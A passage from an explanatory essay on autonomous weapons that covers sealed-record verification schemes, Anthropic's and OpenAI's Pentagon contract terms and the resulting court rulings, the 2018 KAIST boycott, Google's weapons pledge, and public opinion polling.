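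Altmann's 2024 version adds some missing details. An army could send the codes over a secure connection instead of waiting for an inspector. A drone that destroys itself on impact would transmit its data to the console just before the attack. The organisation would request records some months later, usually within about a year, either at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more groups than the army could plausibly have operators for.

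Inspectors can detect violations by checking a small random sample of attack records. Suppose one attack in a hundred broke the rule and each violation left a visible gap in the records. Inspectors who checked 300 attacks at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the army had carried out ten thousand attacks or a million. If only one attack in a thousand broke the rule, their chance would be 26%.

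That calculation assumes every attack is on the inspectors' list. The simplest way to cheat would be to leave the glass box off a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann would make armies register every remotely operated weapon, but a workshop that assembles cheap quadcopters by the thousand could easily keep a few hundred off the register. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they rely on site inspections and national intelligence to reveal cheating on a scale that matters strategically. These might expose a secret fleet of autonomous warships, but probably not a few hundred quadcopters.

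An army could also forge a record before sealing it, since a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record after that point. The army could feed staged video to the console, or have a soldier press a button on cue while software chose the targets. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and Altmann wants researchers to systematically study ways of cheating.

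Armies will worry about secrecy. Gubrud and Altmann expect a thief who stole the database to find only "strings of gibberish", but the time stamps beside the hashes would show when each console was busy, which might be useful to an enemy. The army must also eventually hand over some of the original records, and even a year-old video shows how good the camera was and how the unit chose its targets. Altmann thinks the technology and cost are manageable and the main problem is a lack of political will. He suggests that states could start voluntarily, before any treaty. Each would keep its own records, and an intermediary they trust would hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic.

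Jamming may be a harder problem than either, because a drone cannot transmit its last data once the enemy has cut the link. For a Ukrainian lock-on drone, the record would show the pilot choosing a vehicle, but not whether the drone then swerved towards another.

Sealed records would be useful beyond the ban that Gubrud and Altmann had in mind. They could show what an officer saw and for how long, which is the evidence missing from the dispute over Lavender's twenty-second check. If a treaty allowed autonomous weapons within limits, as most governments in Geneva want, nobody would give a separate command for each target, so there would be no such commands to record. But an army could seal the launch settings instead: the target profile, the ten kilometres of road and the forty minutes. By comparing these with the time and place of each strike, an inspector could establish whether the weapon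 stayed within its limits, but not whether the limits were strict enough.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

Some suppliers have tried to restrict what militaries do with their software. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

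Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he defined fully autonomous weapons as systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He said these weapons would need "proper oversight" but did not define the term.

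Anthropic's condition went further than American policy, under which senior officials can approve a weapon that selects its own targets. But the condition barely addressed the quality of control. Neither a quadcopter whose operator has four seconds to veto each attack nor the guard's gun at the border post takes humans out of the loop *entirely*.

Anthropic also had no way of noticing a breach. In the California case, nobody disputed that the restriction was "purely contractual", that Anthropic could not enforce it technically, or that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

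OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. The contract wording is weaker, because it allows "all lawful purposes" and bars using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

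The Pentagon therefore promised to keep human control where some other rule already requires it, and it is not clear that any rule does. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats objected to the words "human control" in Geneva that March, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause covers almost nothing. The clause does let OpenAI end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its own rules on human control, which OpenAI could not otherwise do.

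OpenAI maintains that the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that this appears to be incorrect, citing the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the foundational treatise on American contract law. The wording seems to support that conclusion. Only the sentence about testing names the directive of 25 January 2023, while the clause on human control refers to "Department policy". The difference could matter soon, because President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

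OpenAI's technical safeguards may restrict use more than the clause does. The company runs its models only in the cloud, not on weapons, and argues that they therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons. It also runs classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, and sends security-cleared engineers to work with the government.

The cloud argument is convincing for a quadcopter that must carry its own computer to keep working under jamming, but weaker for a weapon that stays connected. A model in a data centre could identify a truck in drone footage and send its coordinates to a missile battery, with no person in between. A classifier might not detect this, because a request to find trucks can look the same whether the answer goes to an officer or a launcher.

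Anthropic thus had the stricter condition and no means of checking it, whereas OpenAI has a looser condition and some means of checking.

### Why the Pentagon objected

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In the government's view, those decisions belong to the president and the officials he appoints, not to a company's executives. Thayer adds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

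According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, the company's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. No commander would want to wait on the phone while missiles were approaching.

This is a strong argument against a supplier that approves operations one by one. A general limit agreed in advance is more like an aircraft manufacturer specifying the load at which the wings will fail, which is not considered a veto. Part of Amodei's argument was of this kind, since he thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it and may reasonably want to judge its reliability for itself. Commanders would also struggle if every supplier defined autonomous weapons differently.

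The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should decide. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's condition would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. A supporter of a treaty could agree with Hegseth that such a rule doesn't belong in a company's terms of service, because the company can change them whenever it likes.

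### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

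Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo of 2 March, but two days later he told Amodei in an email about a new contract that "we are very close here". The Pentagon also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

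The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinions. The designation rested on a 2018 law covering the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Although Anthropic could not switch off a model that the Pentagon had already installed, it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

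Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Both rulings can stand, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels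 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

In this case, the Pentagon treated a supplier's question about the use of its software as evidence of a security risk. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. This matters for enforcement because a supplier that cannot see what its customer does has to ask how its product is being used.

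### Who would notice a breach

Suppose an army has promised that a person will approve every attack by its quadcopters. An officer then turns off the approval step, and a quadcopter destroys a farmer's truck.

| Means | Who could detect the breach | What they would have to go on | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | The army's own reviewers, but only beforehand | The menu option, in the design or in tests | Redesign, conditions or rejection |
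| Sealed records | International inspectors, if the drone was registered | A strike without a matching command | An inquiry, then perhaps a prosecution at home |
| Contract like Anthropic's | Nobody at the supplier, unless a user told it | No view of the customer's use | The supplier ends the contract |
| Contract like OpenAI's | The supplier's classifiers and cleared staff | Requests to a model in the cloud | The supplier ends the contract |

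If the quadcopter runs its own software on board, the safeguard in the last row gives no protection, because a cloud supplier sees nothing. Even if the supplier finds out, staff with security clearance cannot simply publish what they learned about a secret operation. Ending the contract might deter an army that depends on one supplier, but the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within a day of Anthropic's refusal.

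Of these means, only the sealed records would give outsiders evidence about a particular attack, but they would need a treaty that the major military powers are unlikely to accept soon. Even with such a treaty, an international organisation could not punish the officer. Gubrud and Altmann leave that to national courts, and would have each state pass laws that penalise violations and require soldiers to refuse to take part in them and to report them. The duty to report may be the most practical part of their proposal, because the operator is the person most likely to notice that requests for approval no longer appear and that somebody has turned off the approval step.

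## Judging what the open letters changed

No treaty yet requires armies to keep their operators in control of autonomous weapons, so assessing the open letters means looking for smaller changes, such as a university's promise, a company's policy or a shift in public opinion. Any of these may have other causes. To judge a letter's effect, a reader can check what its recipients did next, whether they cited it as a reason, what else was happening at the time, and whether the change lasted.

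The 2015 letter is hard to judge by the response it received because it was not addressed to anyone who could reply. The letter with the clearest effect had 56 signatures.

### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the centre was joining "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". According to Fortune (2018), local news also mentioned software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

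AI researchers asked KAIST for an assurance and did not get one, so on 4 April Toby Walsh and more than fifty colleagues from 30 countries announced a boycott of the university. In a letter reprinted in Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

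KAIST replied within hours, according to NDTV. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied that KAIST intended to develop lethal autonomous weapons and ruled out research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". He said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. New Atlas reported that KAIST had removed the original announcement from its website. Crowder (2018) reports that Walsh thought Shin's statement left "some questions unanswered", but the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April.

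The reply came so fast, and copied the researchers' wording so closely, that the letter almost certainly caused it. The timing probably helped too, since a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons opened on the day the boycott ended.

It is less clear what changed apart from the wording. If Shin was right that KAIST had never planned such weapons, the boycott produced only a clarification, but if the newspapers were right, it stopped a weapons programme. The announcement that ended the boycott mentions no inspections, and software for unmanned navigation can steer an armed submarine as well as a survey vessel. Hanwha made no promises, and according to the researchers it already built a fully autonomous sentry robot.

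Still, the researchers got the promise they wanted within five days, while the 2015 signatories have yet to get a ban. The researchers were addressing a single university, their demand was easy for it to meet, and they could withhold visits and joint projects that it valued.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's employees could withhold their work. In 2018 the company was supplying software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out. Google did not renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles. The American privacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), traces those principles to the outcry over Maven.

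Data Center Dynamics quotes the main promise, not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This was narrower than the employees wanted. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage is arguably not a weapon, so the principles did not clearly forbid the project that had led to them.

Google dropped the promise on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change in a blog post, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025). They also said companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security" (The Star, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025).

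The protest therefore changed what Google did for several years, but not what the Pentagon did. Other companies took over the work, and in 2026 American forces used Palantir's version of Maven in the war with Iran. Google employees who did not want to build such software no longer had to, which was part of what they had asked for. By April 2026 Google employees were writing to Pichai again, about classified contracts. That letter had more than 600 signatures, far fewer than the one in 2018, even though Google had grown.

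### What the signatories did later

Google DeepMind also signed the 2018 pledge to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons. Dropping a company policy does not break that pledge, because doing so does not build a weapon. But the contract language that Google reportedly proposed in 2026 ruled out using its Gemini model only in autonomous weapons "without appropriate human control", and the pledge makes no exception for weapons under such control. If Google supplied Gemini for an autonomous weapon under human control, DeepMind, which develops the model, would struggle to explain how it had kept its pledge.

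Other signatories later signed the KAIST boycott in 2018, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had joined the computing experts' call in 2013, and Stuart Russell, who had defended the 2015 letter in print. Nobody monitors the pledge, so the conduct of most of its 5,218 signatories is unknown. Even if they all kept it, that would prove little about its influence, because most people who promise not to build weapons did not intend to build them.

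### Public opinion

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because the Martens Clause, which appears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". They argue that using a weapon most people find abhorrent would violate the clause.

In January 2017, late 2018 and late 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". The question was the same each time and contrasted these weapons with existing drones. Opposition rose from 56% in the first poll to 61% in the second, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), and was still 61% in the third, according to *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).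 Supporters outnumbered opponents only in India, where the sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

The company founders' letter, the KAIST boycott and the 2018 pledge all came between the first two polls, so they may have contributed to the five-point rise. The protest over Maven and the campaign's own publicity may also have contributed, and the polls cannot separate these effects. Human Rights Watch (2021) treated the third poll as a message to political leaders to start negotiating. Asking people whether they want a treaty would serve that purpose more directly. Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that in October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban. The campaign's figure for those in favour was 73%.

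More recent American polls have less uniform results. Benedict Vigers and Justin Lall present Gallup's results from 2025 in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Two organisations published polls on related questions during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: the technology-policy think tank ITIF, in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

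| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | More favourable to the weapons | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, November 2020 to January 2021 | 20,505 adults in 28 countries | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 21% support | 61% oppose |
| Gallup, 2025 | American adults | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% support | 48% oppose |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same | The same, if other countries develop them first | 53% support | 32% oppose |
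| ITIF, 25 February 2026 | 1,976 American adults | Researching or deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% favour deployment | 49% favour research without deployment |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March 2026 | 2,200 American adults | Safeguards against AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight | 18% against safeguards | 66% for safeguards |

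The table does not show a trend, because each organisation asked a different question. The last question covers two subjects, so someone who cared only about surveillance would also have said yes. The Gallup result is the most awkward for campaigners, because support for AI weapons rose by 14 points when people imagined other countries building them first. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) names China, but Vigers and Lall describe a question about other nations in general.

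### How the question changes the answer

In an early survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Researchers have studied how such opinions shift by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a story. Michael Horowitz later found that opposition weakened substantially when the weapons had greater military value than the alternatives.

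Carpenter (2016) objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz's experiment had prompted people to think about usefulness and disregard morality. In Carpenter's view, it therefore measured when people abandon their moral starting point rather than what public conscience is. Horowitz (2016) replied on the same blog that opposition depends on context, and credited Carpenter's survey as the starting point for his own work. Both could be right. A poll without context fairly records people's first reaction, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty will also hear about military usefulness.

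*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment on the argument that these weapons make mistakes. The researchers asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for an attack on insurgents during a UN-mandated operation. People disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support for it rose quickly when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling people that commanders would be responsible for any civilian deaths made no clear difference.

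Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). Information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The Gallup respondents were therefore reacting instead to the prospect that a rival would have the weapons and their own country would not.

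Opposition on principle ought to be more stable. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that stability depends on moral conviction and on whether people object to the weapon itself or to its results. In the last Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents (about 40% of everyone polled) said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while only 42% of opponents mentioned technical failures. Yet the responses of the 999 Americans gave only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove their opposition. People may choose the moral reason from a list because it sounds best, or they may hold it sincerely but give it up when the alternative is more civilian deaths.

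A much larger survey found that people accept many military uses of AI and are most uneasy about fully autonomous lethal force. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The least popular in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 7-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Ipsos had described much the same ability and found a majority opposed. Calling the weapon a defence system probably made it more acceptable, and Jungherr and colleagues expect stronger opposition on principle to an offensive version.

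Belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about the fully autonomous system roughly four times as strongly as moral opposition to machines that kill. Someone who likes AI at work may therefore be easier to persuade about military AI than the campaign assumes.

There is less evidence about experts. *Algorithmic Aversion?* mentions surveys that indicate some aversion among AI and machine-learning researchers too. By January 2016, 3,037 researchers had signed the 2015 letter, but that number doesn't show how common their view was, because colleagues who disagreed or had no opinion did not sign.

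### Why mines and lasers were easier

The 2015 signatories pointed to blinding lasers as a precedent, and campaigners often mention landmines. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaigns against those weapons with the one against autonomous weapons and concluded that copying them was a mistake. Sauer is a sympathetic critic who belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which organised the scientists' letter of 2013.

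The campaign against mines had photographs of survivors with missing limbs, data from field hospitals, and studies that cast doubt on the weapon's military value. When the CCW produced only restrictions, Canada led negotiations outside it, with decisions by two-thirds majority, and finished a treaty in 14 months. The campaign against blinding lasers had hardly any victims to show, but everybody can imagine losing their sight. The ICRC held four expert meetings on the medical, technical and legal questions. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one, and got it limited to lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

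Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, because the damage looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Rosert and Sauer argue that the deeper problem is that autonomy is a function, not a kind of weapon. An army can add it to almost any weapon, use it for some tasks and switch it off for others. A mine is easy to recognise, but the same quadcopter may be remotely controlled one day and autonomous the next. Campaigners find it hard to stigmatise something without a clear boundary. The phrase "killer robots" attracts the press but makes the subject sound like science fiction.

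Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended requiring human control over all weapons instead of banning one category. They also wanted campaigners to rely more on human dignity and less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which better technology may disprove. They thought supporters should press the CCW to vote by majority rather than move the talks elsewhere.

The campaign had already moved towards the first of these. Its 2019 treaty outline included a positive obligation to keep human control, as Rosert and Sauer acknowledge. Many campaigners now combine that obligation with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, rather than on all autonomous weapons. On method, campaigners have defended the older approach. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based partly on campaigners' views, recommends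 adapting messages, partnerships and tactics while keeping the fundamental principles.

Events since 2020 support some of Rosert and Sauer's case. Diplomats spent years arguing over what counts as an autonomous weapon, and the consensus rule prevented a treaty mandate. But their remedies have not clearly worked. Governments accepted a general need for "control and human judgment" and then removed most of the details, along with the reference to ethical considerations. The dignity argument is hard to rebut with better sensors, but it did not persuade the governments that mattered most, and the experiments give little reason to think it would move the public much further.

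The comparison has limits, as the paper acknowledges. Three cases cannot show which factor matters most, and both earlier campaigns succeeded. The laser ban came from a less concerted campaign than the other two, which suggests that an army's willingness to do without a weapon may matter more than the quality of the argument against it.

### Where the credit belongs

The letters did not put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. Before the first letter came out, Human Rights Watch had published its report, the campaign had launched, and a UN human rights expert had issued a report in the summer of 2013. The computing experts released that letter only a month before the CCW agreed to hold a meeting. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments agree almost unanimously that the campaign put the subject on the agenda. The Pentagon issued its first directive before any of the letters, and too soon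 after the Human Rights Watch report to have been responding to it.

The 2015 letter can more plausibly be credited with attracting press attention. Sauer (2016) noted widespread coverage in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, particularly after the letter's release. The Future of Life Institute followed the letter with *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film made with Russell's advice. Researchers' signatures also gave the campaign technical authority that lawyers and disarmament specialists could not supply alone.

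Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states calling for a ban in 2020. By the middle of the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots was reporting that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Support has grown, but it has not necessarily tripled, because the two counts measure different positions. The campaign deserves some of the credit because it lobbied governments directly, and states from the Global South in particular have acknowledged its influence. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza also gave governments their own reasons to worry.

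The red lines that OpenAI announced in February 2026 are harder to credit to an open letter. They resemble what some OpenAI employees had requested a day earlier, but the company was negotiating during Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon, and that dispute would have forced it to take a position anyway.

No letter visibly slowed the weapons' development. The 2015 signatories had predicted that an arms race would be virtually inevitable once any major power pushed ahead, and when Walsh announced the KAIST boycott in 2018, he said the race had already begun. Jamming in Ukraine has since given both armies a pressing reason to want drones that can attack without a radio link. Google's executives cited competition when they dropped their promise, and many Americans changed their answer when Gallup mentioned other countries. The signatories seem to have understood the competitive pressure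 correctly, but they could not relieve it without the cooperation of the competing governments.
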